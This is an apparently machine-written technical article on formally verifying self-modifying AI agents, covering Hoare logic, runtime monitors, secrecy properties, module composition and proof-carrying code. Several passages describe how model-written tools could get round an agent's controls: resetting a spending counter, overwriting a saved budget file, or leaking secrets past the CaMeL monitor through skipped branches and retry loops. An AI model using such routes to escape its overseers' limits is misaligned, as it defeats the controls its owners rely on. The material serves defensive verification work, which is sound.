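# Formal verification and proof-carrying code for software agents that rewrite themselves

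## Agents that rewrite themselves, and what a proof about a program says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program has a stated property. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with such a proof, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Both techniques work most easily on code that does not change after it has been proved to have the property. Self-modifying agents are programs that pursue tasks and can change their own code, their tools or their successor versions, so a proof about one version may not apply to the next.

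Nobody can prove that a self-rewriting agent is correct as a whole, mainly because nobody can specify in logic what a language model should reply. It is more realistic to prove things about parts of the agent, for example that its spending stays under a limit or that it never writes outside one folder. The hard part is keeping those proofs valid while the agent rewrites the surrounding code.

### What the agents change

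The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines current agents as a language model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary program code that builds the prompt, reads the reply, runs whatever tool the reply specifies and feeds the result back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. The model cannot delete a file itself, for example, but it can produce text requesting the deletion, which the harness then carries out.

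The mildest changes affect only the instructions and notes that the harness loads at the start of a session. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on 30 software issues and asked it after each one to propose improvements to its own setup. It made 125 proposals. One came from a session on the algebra library SymPy, in which the agent had tried to run the tests with a program that was missing from the machine. It proposed a two-line note naming the right program. The mistake occurred in all five sessions without the note and in none with it. A less successful note gave the agent a list of known test failures for another project, with an instruction to attribute any other failure to its own edits. On an unrelated issue, the agent did extra checking in four of five sessions with this note and in none without it. Of the seven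 trials in which the targeted problem came up, the change ended the repeated work in two, reduced it in one and made no difference in four. People chose which proposals to carry out.

An agent can also write new tools or edit its own harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its own code base. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, began with a 49-line Python file containing a prompt of a few sentences, a tool for running shell commands, and a loop. The same model first solved a batch of tasks on this harness, then, in a fresh session, read the records of those attempts and edited the harness it was running on. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the file grew to 430 lines in five rounds and 524 after two more. The additions included a way of compressing long histories and a step of independent review. After the first five rounds, the harness scored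 about 5 points above the original on tasks it had not seen. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a harness that scored below the original.

In Xu's setup, a rewrite also had to pass an acceptance check before it took effect. An outer program confirmed that the edit touched only the harness, changed something besides the notes, and stayed within a limit on new lines, and that the edited harness could get through one task with a dummy model. These conditions are sensible, but none of them restricts what the new code may do once it runs.

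An agent can also work on successor versions. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an agent that has one graphics processor and ten hours to train small language models further, though these models are not its own. At a much larger scale, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that write research code and monitor training runs, while people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

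Direct changes to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its replies, are rarer. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 108 published methods by what they change. Fifty-one change assets such as memory, skills and tools, 43 change the harness or the way the work is organised, and 14 change the model. These are counts of papers, and the agents people actually run may look different. Most methods that change weights use training. As an exception, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) let an open model with 27 billion parameters overwrite its own weights by hand, with training blocked. The model's best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. In five of eight sessions it withdrew its edit. A smaller model of the same family submitted an edit that reduced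 its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### A small example agent

Consider an agent with five parts:

- a language model, which produces text;
- a file tool, which reads and writes files in one folder;
- a network tool, which sends requests to other computers, some of which charge for the answer;
- a spending counter, which holds two numbers, `spent` and `limit`, and which the harness consults before each paid request;
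- a loader, which takes the source code of a tool the model has just written and adds it to the tools the harness can run.

The harness is everything except the model, perhaps a few hundred lines of code. The agent's owner wants to know that it never changes a file outside the folder and that `spent` never exceeds `limit`. Both are safety properties, which roughly means they require that some bad event never happens.

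A proof of such a property can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text. If the harness refuses every request that would break the limit, it doesn't matter whether the model is wise, confused or malicious. The proof also holds when the model gets new instructions or even new weights, because these change only which texts it is likely to produce. Problems start with the loader, when the harness runs code that the model wrote. Suppose the model writes a tool for converting dates that contains the line `spent := 0`. If the harness runs that tool with the same powers as its own code, the counter no longer reliably shows how much has been spent.

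### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The usual notation for proofs about programs goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* of 1969. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of code. P, the precondition, is a statement about the values of the variables before C runs, and Q, the postcondition, is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when C finishes. P and Q together are a specification, the formal statement that a proof about the program establishes.

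Now let the example agent buy the same item, at a fixed price, as often as its budget allows:

```
spent := 0;
while spent + price ≤ limit do
    spent := spent + price
```

The owner wants to prove the triple with precondition 0 ≤ limit and postcondition spent ≤ limit. The number of rounds depends on the price and the limit, and the proof has to cover every price and every limit, so it can't follow the program round by round. Instead it uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is spent ≤ limit. The proof also needs a rule for assignments. A statement holds of `spent` after `spent := e` exactly if it held of the expression e before, so one substitutes e for `spent` in the statement and checks the result. That leaves three things to show.

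1. The invariant holds when the loop begins. Substituting 0 for `spent` gives 0 ≤ limit, which is the precondition.
2. One round preserves it. A round happens only if spent + price ≤ limit. Substituting spent + price for `spent` in the invariant gives that very formula.
3. When the loop ends, the postcondition follows. It is the same statement as the invariant, so it does.

These three formulas are called verification conditions. A program can compute them from the code, the specification and the invariant, and if they are true, the triple is true. Finding the invariant takes thought. *Hoare Logic, Part II*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, describes the recipe for annotating a program as almost mechanical "with the exception of finding loop invariants". If we choose a poor invariant, such as "true", which always holds, the first two conditions become trivial but the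 third fails. It requires spent ≤ limit to follow from spent + price > limit, which is all we know when the loop stops.

The result can be misread in two ways. The first concerns programs that never finish. If the price is 0, the loop runs forever, and the triple is still true because it applies only to runs that end. Hoare stated explicitly that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. The invariant is therefore more useful than the postcondition for an agent meant to run indefinitely, since it holds after every round whether or not the loop ends.

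The other trap is the computer's arithmetic. Hoare's paper includes a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and in one version of it 3 + 1 wraps round to 0. Suppose the program runs on that version with a limit of 3 and a price of 1. After three purchases `spent` reaches 3, the next purchase sets it back to 0, and the agent goes on buying without end. Throughout, spent ≤ limit is true and all three verification conditions hold. The proof is valid, but it is about the variable `spent`, which no longer matches the amount of money the agent has spent.

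### What a test covers, and what a proof covers

If the price and the limit are 32-bit numbers, an ordinary size, there are about 18 billion billion combinations. A machine testing a million per second would need more than half a million years to try them all. The three short steps above cover every combination. Programmers try a reasonable range of cases and then, as Hoare observed, believe the program will always work.

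Tests have the advantage of running the actual system. The proof above makes an assumption about arithmetic but none about the compiler, the network or the seller's price list, and a test may reveal a fault in any of them. Testing can also find faults in the tools that do the proving. In *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) tested Boogie, a program verifier, by generating random programs, executing them according to a formal definition of their language, and running the same programs through Boogie. They argue that such testing is useful even for a fully verified tool, because it exercises the parts that the formal model leaves out.

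Tests and proofs each apply to one version of the code, so neither automatically covers a changed version. But proofs can be reused in ways that tests mostly can't. Hoare pointed out that the proof for a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that a subroutine can always be replaced by another that "satisfies the same criterion of correctness". If the example agent swaps its file tool for a new one that meets the same specification, the proof about the rest of the harness still holds. For this to work, the specification must include everything the rest of the harness relies on, including what the tool must leave unchanged. The date converter that resets `spent` could meet a specification that covers only date conversion.

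Somebody still has to produce a proof for the new tool, but checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Hoare's proof for a program that divides by repeated subtraction has twelve lines, and the last follows from lines 5 and 11 by the rule for running one piece of program after another. A proof checker can confirm this just by comparing patterns of symbols, and the core of some checkers is under a thousand lines of code. Finding a proof is harder because there are infinitely many invariants to try, and for a sufficiently expressive logic no procedure can settle every question. The search can still be left to something unreliable, such as a language model, because a bad guess only wastes time if the checker is sound.

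This work often uses the proof assistants Lean and Rocq, along with SMT solvers. Lean is also a programming language, and people or programs write proofs in it that a small core program checks step by step. Rocq, called Coq until recently, is older and built on the same principle. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula about numbers, arrays or machine words true. Given the negation of a verification condition, it finds a counterexample, shows that none exists, or stops without an answer.

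### What "lightweight" means

Jackson and Wing's short 1996 essay *Lightweight formal methods* gave the phrase its meaning. They complained that a proof usually costs ten times as much as the specification it is about, and that the specification alone often costs more than a project can afford. They proposed formal methods that are deliberately partial in four respects.

A specification language should be limited enough for a machine to analyse, even if it then cannot express some things. The model should cover only the details that are worth the effort, and its writer should know beforehand which risks it addresses and where it will fall short. The analysis should be partial too. Since most specifications contain errors, Jackson and Wing would rather give up the ability to find proofs than the ability to detect errors reliably. Their objection to ordinary testing for bugs was that it samples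 too few cases, so "it fails to show their presence". A large system also needs several partial specifications, and they conceded that how to combine these was not well understood. The example agent already has this problem. It has one specification for files and another for spending, and its file tool could perhaps overwrite the file in which the counter keeps its total.

Many engineers now use the word for automated testing against a formal description. Losavio and colleagues call random testing lightweight in this sense. Amazon's engineers do much the same with ShardStore, a storage system of more than 40,000 lines. They automatically compare it with small reference programs and accept a weaker guarantee than full verification would give.

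For self-modifying agents, it makes more sense to lighten the method by keeping the proof and narrowing what it covers. This departs from Jackson and Wing on the third point. They had in mind an engineer looking for design mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and for that purpose a good bug-finder is more useful than a proof that never gets finished. A loader, however, has to accept or refuse code that perhaps no person has read, and a search that finds no errors doesn't rule them out unless it was exhaustive. A lightweight proof here therefore covers chosen properties of chosen modules, where a module is a part of the agent with a stated interface that someone can check and replace separately. For the example agent, it might establish that every paid request goes through the counter and that the counter never exceeds its limit, but it would not cover whether the agent bought anything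 worth having.

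## Which safety properties one module can be shown to have by itself

A spending limit is a safety property because an agent that exceeds it cannot undo the violation later. A requirement to finish the job is instead a liveness property, since an agent that hasn't finished yet may still do so. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines this distinction.

They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and repeat the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Write σ[i] for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

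σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[i]β ∉ P.

Every run that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Suppose the rule is "`spent` never exceeds `limit`", the limit is 10, and `spent` takes the values 0, 4, 8, 12. The run breaks the rule at the fourth state, and no later value of `spent` can change that. The definition allows anything to count as bad, as long as there is an identifiable point at which it has happened.

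"The agent eventually answers its owner" fails this test, since an agent that has been silent for a million steps may answer at the next one. Alpern and Schneider call P a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that is in P. Termination is the standard example. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For program correctness, the safety property is the Hoare triple, which rules out stopping in a wrong state, and the liveness property is termination.

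One proves safety by finding an invariant, and usually proves liveness by finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. In the purchasing loop of the previous section, limit − spent falls by the price in each round, so the loop ends if the price is a positive whole number. An agent's main loop has no such quantity, because the model may go on requesting tools indefinitely. The usual solution is to limit the number of calls. "The agent makes at most 500 calls to the model" is a safety property, and the 501st call would be the bad event.

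### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can run beside a program and stop it just before it does something forbidden, which avoids having to prove in advance that the program never does it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor has information only about the current run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor also can't look ahead, so the policy can't allow a run whose beginning it forbids. Any violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

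Schneider's example is the rule that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory. It starts in the state "nothing read" and moves to "has read" at the first file read, after which it permits no sends. In the example agent, the harness could hold this bit and refuse network requests once it is set. The hard part is deciding what counts as sending. Schneider warned that some ways of sending a message may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the monitor enforces the intended rule only if it catches all of them. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's memory, a condition that the date converter containing `spent := 0` violates.

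A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. The rule "nobody waits more than five seconds for the printer" is broken at an identifiable moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can only halt the program. A monitor that can insert a missing action, such as a log entry after each purchase, can enforce somewhat more.

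### Secrecy and other comparisons between runs

Suppose the agent's folder contains a password, and the agent sends a request for the weather in Oslo. If a different password would have led it to ask about Rome, the request leaks information about the password. Secrecy therefore depends on comparing runs, and can't be defined as a set of individually acceptable runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on the set of all possible runs of a program. Its main example is noninterference, which roughly requires that changing the secret inputs never changes what an outsider observes. Another example is an average response time below one second across all runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also classes robustness as a hyperproperty, since it concerns what happens when the input changes slightly.

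A leak that Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe makes the difficulty concrete. CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, labels values that depend on secrets and refuses to let them influence outgoing messages. In essence, the leaking code is:

```
tmp := true;  rich := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send_email
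```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and receives the secret label. The next branch then doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and is still treated as public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so the attacker can tell which case holds. The monitor misses this leak because it follows only the branch taken, and so doesn't label `rich` when the program skips the assignment to it.

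One remedy is to enforce a stricter safety property. The rule against sending after reading prevents file contents from leaving through the network, but it also blocks the harmless weather request. The alternative is to prove a property of pairs of runs, by considering two copies of the program with different secrets and looking for an invariant that relates their states.

A rewrite that only removes possible runs preserves every safety property the program had, because the remaining runs were all acceptable before. Clarkson and Schneider show that such a rewrite can still break secrecy. For example, a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them, has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit only removes possible runs, but it leaks the bit every time.

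### The model as an arbitrary input

The example agent's file tool shows how a proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text. Here is a simple version of its write operation:

```
write(path, text):
    parts := split path at every "/"
    if some part is "", "." or ".." then refuse
    else disk_write(folder + "/" + path, text)
```

Testing the parts of the path matters because `..` means the parent folder. A tool that checked only whether the full path begins with `/work/` would accept `/work/../home/key` and write outside `/work/`.

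The claim is that, for every path and every text, any disk write lands inside the folder. If the tool refuses, there is no write. Otherwise, we can follow the path one part at a time, starting at the folder. The invariant is that the current location is the folder or something inside it. This holds at the start, and it holds after each step because each part is an ordinary name, which leads to something directly inside the current location. The path has at least one part, since an empty path splits into a single empty part and the tool refuses it. The final location is therefore inside the folder.

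A second induction extends this from one call to a whole run. Let I(s) mean that, in state s, no file outside the folder has changed since the agent started, and let step(s, t) be the state after the harness has processed the model's text t. Two facts suffice:

- I(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state;
- for every state s and every text t, I(s) implies I(step(s, t)).

So the invariant I holds in every state the agent can reach, whatever the model writes. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its system on the same induction and treats the model as the adversary.

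The proof assumes that an ordinary name leads to something inside the current folder. A symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another place, breaks this assumption. Because of this, the machine-checked theorem for the runtime in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) covers confinement for the path's text, and the runtime checks links while the agent runs.

If an agent has a loader, text that the harness only parses is still input, but text that it executes becomes part of `step`. The second fact above must then hold for every program the model could write, and it plainly doesn't if those programs have the harness's full powers. Garby and colleagues solve this by restricting the language. In their harness, written in Lean, the model is an oracle, a function that supplies replies. Their secrecy theorem covers every program in their small language, including programs the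 model writes during the run, but the agent has to do its work in that language.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker may have planted text weeks earlier. Its Lean proofs cover every strategy an agent could follow using a fixed set of memory operations. The first theorem is an ordinary safety property that holds if, whenever an argument reaches a sensitive tool, the user has either typed exactly that value or confirmed it for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted memory. If the confirmation screens and decisions match, the agent's actions match too, so hidden text can influence the agent only through what the screen displays. Neither theorem protects a user who confirms a malicious value.

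A property that holds for every output also holds for useless ones, so this method can't show that the agent makes progress (liveness). *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026), which presents a design for device drivers that a model regenerates, excludes liveness from its guarantee because a driver may propose nothing or always pick the worst action the rules permit. A file tool that refuses every request also satisfies confinement. For this reason, *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a system for controlling agents' permissions, checks separately whether a policy blocks forbidden actions and whether it still lets the intended work finish.

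### Ten properties, sorted

The table applies these distinctions to things an owner might want from an agent. The properties that can be shown from one module alone concern only that module's behaviour.

| Property | Kind | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety: code uses only the memory it was given | Safety | One module |
| File confinement: the file tool writes only in its folder | Safety | One module, given a correct account of the disk |
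| No network use by a tool such as the date converter | Safety | One module |
| Termination of a tool | Liveness | One module, if it doesn't wait for the model or the network |
| Functional correctness: a sorting function really sorts | Safety and liveness | One module, once someone has written the specification |
| Spending limit for the agent | Safety | Several modules: the counter, the network tool, and anything that can change the total |
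| Secrecy of a file's contents | Hyperproperty | Several modules: whatever reads the file and whatever communicates with the outside |
| No leaks through timing | Hyperproperty | Several modules, together with the compiler and the processor |
| "The patch is right" | No general formal statement | Someone must first say what "right" means for this patch |
| "Does not deceive" | No formal statement | Only substitutes are provable |

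Some rows in the table would be different for the whole agent. The file tool can be perfectly confined to the agent's folder while a newly loaded tool writes anywhere on the disk. To show that the whole agent stays in its folder, one must also show that no other module can reach the disk.

The last two rows differ from the rest because more computing power wouldn't help. A request such as "fix the crash when the file is empty" leaves out nearly everything the program should keep doing, and Eisenach and colleagues state that nothing in their system shows a patch to be correct. For a small function, one can write the missing specification. Deception is harder to specify because a definition would have to refer to what the model believes and what the reader will infer. One could prove that every figure in the agent's report also appears in its log, which would be useful, but an agent can mislead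 its owner with accurate figures. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which presents a model of agent permissions with 139 machine-checked theorems, lists agent intent among the things Lean does not prove.

### Combining modules

Schneider observed that monitors that only halt the program enforce all their policies at once when run together, because stopping more runs never breaks a safety property. Modules that rely on each other are harder to combine, and the usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning.

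Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the statement that module M guarantees G in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption A. If A is "true", M needs no assumption. The basic rule is:

from ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two modules running together.

M₁ is the spending counter. It keeps `spent` in a variable that no other module can write, and it handles one request at a time. It approves a purchase at price p only if spent + p ≤ limit, and it adds p to `spent` before giving the approval. The invariant from the previous section then yields A, the property that the approved prices never add up to more than the limit. M₂ is the network tool, which sends a paid request only if it has an unused approval for that price. Each request has its own approval, so the total price of the requests sent is no more than the total approved. Under assumption A, that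 total is within the limit. The rule gives the result for the pair, and neither proof mentions the other module's code. If the agent rewrites its network tool, only the proof about M₂ needs redoing.

Shivakumar and colleagues use the same order of events in Agenra. Its core, written and verified in Lean, deducts from a quota before the tool runs, and a failed call still counts because the outcome may be unknown. Their proofs also assume one call at a time. Without that assumption, two simultaneous requests for 6 under a limit of 10 could both read `spent` as 0 before either adds to it. Both would then pass the test, and the agent would spend 12.

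Now suppose the counter saves its total in `/work/total.txt` so that the total survives a restart, and the file tool may write only inside `/work`. The file tool's proof is still valid, since `total.txt` is inside that folder. The counter's proof is valid too, but it now assumes that nothing else changes `total.txt`. If the model uses the file tool to write "0" to that file and the agent restarts, the agent can spend its whole budget again. Each module has kept its own guarantee, but nobody checked that the file tool's guarantee implies the counter's assumption before combining the two. Moving the total out of `/work` fixes this, as does adding "does not change `total.txt`" to the file tool's specification.

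Rules can interfere through shared state even inside one module. In an example from Agenra, an agent is allowed to delete A once and B once, and the system checks the permission for B before the one for A. If the owner loosens the B permission to cover either object, deleting A first uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, as the owner intended it to, but it can delete A a second time, which the original rules forbade.

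Garby and colleagues describe another bad combination in CaMeL, whose monitor runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the analysis left out. Whether the monitor blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one bit. Most guarantees of this type allow a leak of that size, but the loop lets an attacker repeat the run with a different question each time and extract the whole secret.

Two modules can sometimes safely assume each other's guarantees. Suppose the harness keeps its list of permitted folders in a file outside those folders. The file tool stays within the permitted folders as long as the list is intact, and the list stays intact as long as the file tool stays within them. This reasoning avoids circularity because each guarantee for the next step depends only on what has happened so far. The list is intact at the start, so the first write leaves it intact, and the same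 holds for every later write.

Liveness guarantees cannot be unrolled this way. For example, a network tool might wait to send a request until a counter has recorded it, while the counter waits to record the request until the tool has sent it. Each will do its part if the other does, so both conditional guarantees are true, but both wait forever and the request is never sent.

### Rice's theorem

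The loader cannot correctly determine, for every possible new tool, whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a tool ever writes outside its folder. If a checker D could, it could also tell whether any computation Q that touches no files finishes. We would build a tool that runs Q and then writes to `/home/key`, which is outside the tool's folder. The tool breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes, so D's answer about the tool would also tell us whether Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every Q.

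The theorem does not affect the proof about the file tool above, which concerns one particular program. It rules out a checker that is right about all programs and always gives an answer, but a loader does not need such a checker. It can accept the tools for which it has a valid proof and reject the rest, including some that are safe. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* argues that whoever writes a piece of code understands it best, so it is sensible to ask them for the proof. An agent that writes its own tools can also choose to write ones that are easy to prove safe. A tool such as a date converter rarely needs code whose safety depends on whether a search ever ends.

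In any fixed proof system, some safe tools cannot be proved safe. If every safe tool had a proof, a program could search through all possible proofs while running the tool on all inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the program would be the checker D, which cannot exist.

Undecidability means that no single method works for every case. Any particular model could still be perfectly safe, so Wu and colleagues can't infer from the undecidability of a model's behaviour that the states it can reach under attack must include unsafe ones. Their monitor doesn't depend on this argument, since the induction behind it works for any model.

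### Proofs about the model itself

Treating the model as an arbitrary input gives up on proving anything about the model. A separate field tries to do exactly that. It writes a neural network as a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and asks whether an output condition ψ holds for every input in a given set X:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

The most common case is robustness. X contains an image and every image that differs from it by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and ψ requires the network to put them all in the same class.

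*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of the calculation. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. The method that needs the least computation tracks only a range for each number. It computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂ but doesn't record how they are related, so its range for z is −4 to 4. It therefore can't prove that z ≤ 3 and returns "unknown", even though the property is true.

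A more thorough method cuts X into pieces. Halving both input ranges produces four pieces, and the same quick calculation gives z ≤ 3 in each, which proves the required bound. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in all cases. In practice, the graphics processor often runs out of memory first.

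An annual competition gives a fair picture of what the tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. The coding agent Claude Code did most of the work on the 2026 second-place tool over two months, under the direction of two people.

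The networks in the 2026 competition range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, is used in only 18 problems. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, are far smaller. Two of them classify images and have roughly 70,000 parameters each, with two layers in one and three in the other. The team that proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The one network that classifies sentences has about 4,000 parameters. Its input is 30 numbers instead of words, so a proof about it does not cover the program that turns a sentence into those numbers.

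By comparison, the open model that overwrote its own weights in the experiment by Fan and colleagues has 27 billion parameters, nearly two hundred times as many as the largest network in the competition. It is also harder to specify which inputs to check for a language model. A small box around an image is a natural set of inputs, but sentences have no equally natural neighbourhood. One could instead check all texts up to some length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A method that uses the model's internal structure might avoid this, but it would still need a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that fit a certain grammar.

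Even a successful proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and the rounded result can depend on the order of additions. Ladner and colleagues therefore test each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they concede that a borderline case could get a different verdict in another. Hoare's toy computer illustrated the same gap between arithmetic on paper and in the machine.

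A proof about a network applies only to the particular weights it was written for. If an agent changes itself by training the network further, someone must prove the property again for the new weights.

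## How proof-carrying code works

The example agent's loader can safely add a new tool if it has a valid proof about that tool. Someone still has to define what the proof must establish, find the proof, and make sure it concerns the code that will run. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) divides this work between a host, which runs the code, and a producer, which supplies it. The host in the paper is an operating system's kernel, which can access all of a machine's memory. An application can save time by installing some of its own machine code in the kernel, but one bad write there can crash the machine.

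### The protocol

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* of 1997 gives the underlying theory. The exchange has six steps.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure for computing a verification condition from machine code, the rules and axioms that proofs may use, and a precondition describing the state in which the host will call the code. It may also contain a postcondition for the state in which the code returns.
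2. The producer writes or compiles the code, and adds an invariant for each loop.
3. The producer runs the published procedure on the code to obtain the verification condition.
4. The producer proves this condition, by any method, and attaches the proof to the code.
5. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it has received, and confirms that the attached proof is a correct proof of that formula.
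6. The host runs the code any number of times, with no further checks.

The host has to recompute the condition because a producer could otherwise attach a flawless proof that 1 = 1.

Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that works like the real one, except that it tests a condition rd(a) before reading address a and a condition wr(a) before writing to it. If a test fails, the processor gets stuck. Their safety theorem covers any program whose verification condition has a proof. If such a program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then at every point it has either returned in a state that satisfies the postcondition or can take another step. The program therefore never gets stuck, which means every test succeeds and the real processor can omit the tests without behaving differently.

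### A table entry in the kernel

In Necula and Lee's small example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process. Each entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, and may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not access anything else in the kernel's memory. The kernel puts the address of the process's entry in register r0, then runs code that the process supplies.

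In the formulas, rm stands for the whole contents of memory and sel(rm, a) for the word at address a. Registers hold 64-bit numbers, so ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction that wrap round at 2⁶⁴. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The precondition is:

r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

Under the precondition, r0 holds a proper 64-bit number, both words are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. Since the precondition doesn't mention any other address, no proof can show that another address is readable or writable.

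The producer's program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. With assignments in place of the processor's own notation, it looks like this:

```
1  r1 := r0 + 8           address of the data word
2  r0 := mem[r0 + 8]      the data word
3  r2 := mem[r1 - 8]      the tag
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0 go to 7
6  mem[r1] := r0
7  return
```

Necula and Lee made the program awkward on purpose. It overwrites the address in r0 with the data, reads the tag indirectly through r1, and does the addition before testing whether it may store the result. Optimised machine code is full of such tricks, and they wanted to show that the tricks do not prevent a proof.

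The procedure for computing the verification condition works backwards from the last line. For each line it produces the condition under which it is safe to continue from there:

- For a return, this is the postcondition, which here is just "true".
- For an assignment r := e, it is the next line's condition with e substituted for r, as in Hoare's rule.
- For a read r := mem[a], it is rd(a) together with the next line's condition, with sel(rm, a) substituted for r.
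- For a write to mem[a], it is wr(a) together with the next line's condition, with the updated memory substituted for rm.
- For a branch, it is the condition of each possible next line, on the assumption that the program goes there.

Applied to the program, and with trivial parts left out, the rules give:

| Line | Condition for continuing safely |
|---|---|
| 7 | true |
| 6 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
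| 4 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 2 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 1 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

The verification condition is that, for every r0 and every rm, the precondition implies the condition for line 1. The proof is short:

1. r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. The policy has an arithmetic rule that e ⊕ d ⊖ d = e whenever e mod 2⁶⁴ = e, and the precondition states that r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0.
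2. rd(r0 ⊕ 8) is part of the precondition.
3. rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) follows from rd(r0) in the precondition, because the two addresses are equal.
4. Suppose sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0. Because the addresses are equal, sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0, and the precondition then gives wr(r0 ⊕ 8). This proves the implication.

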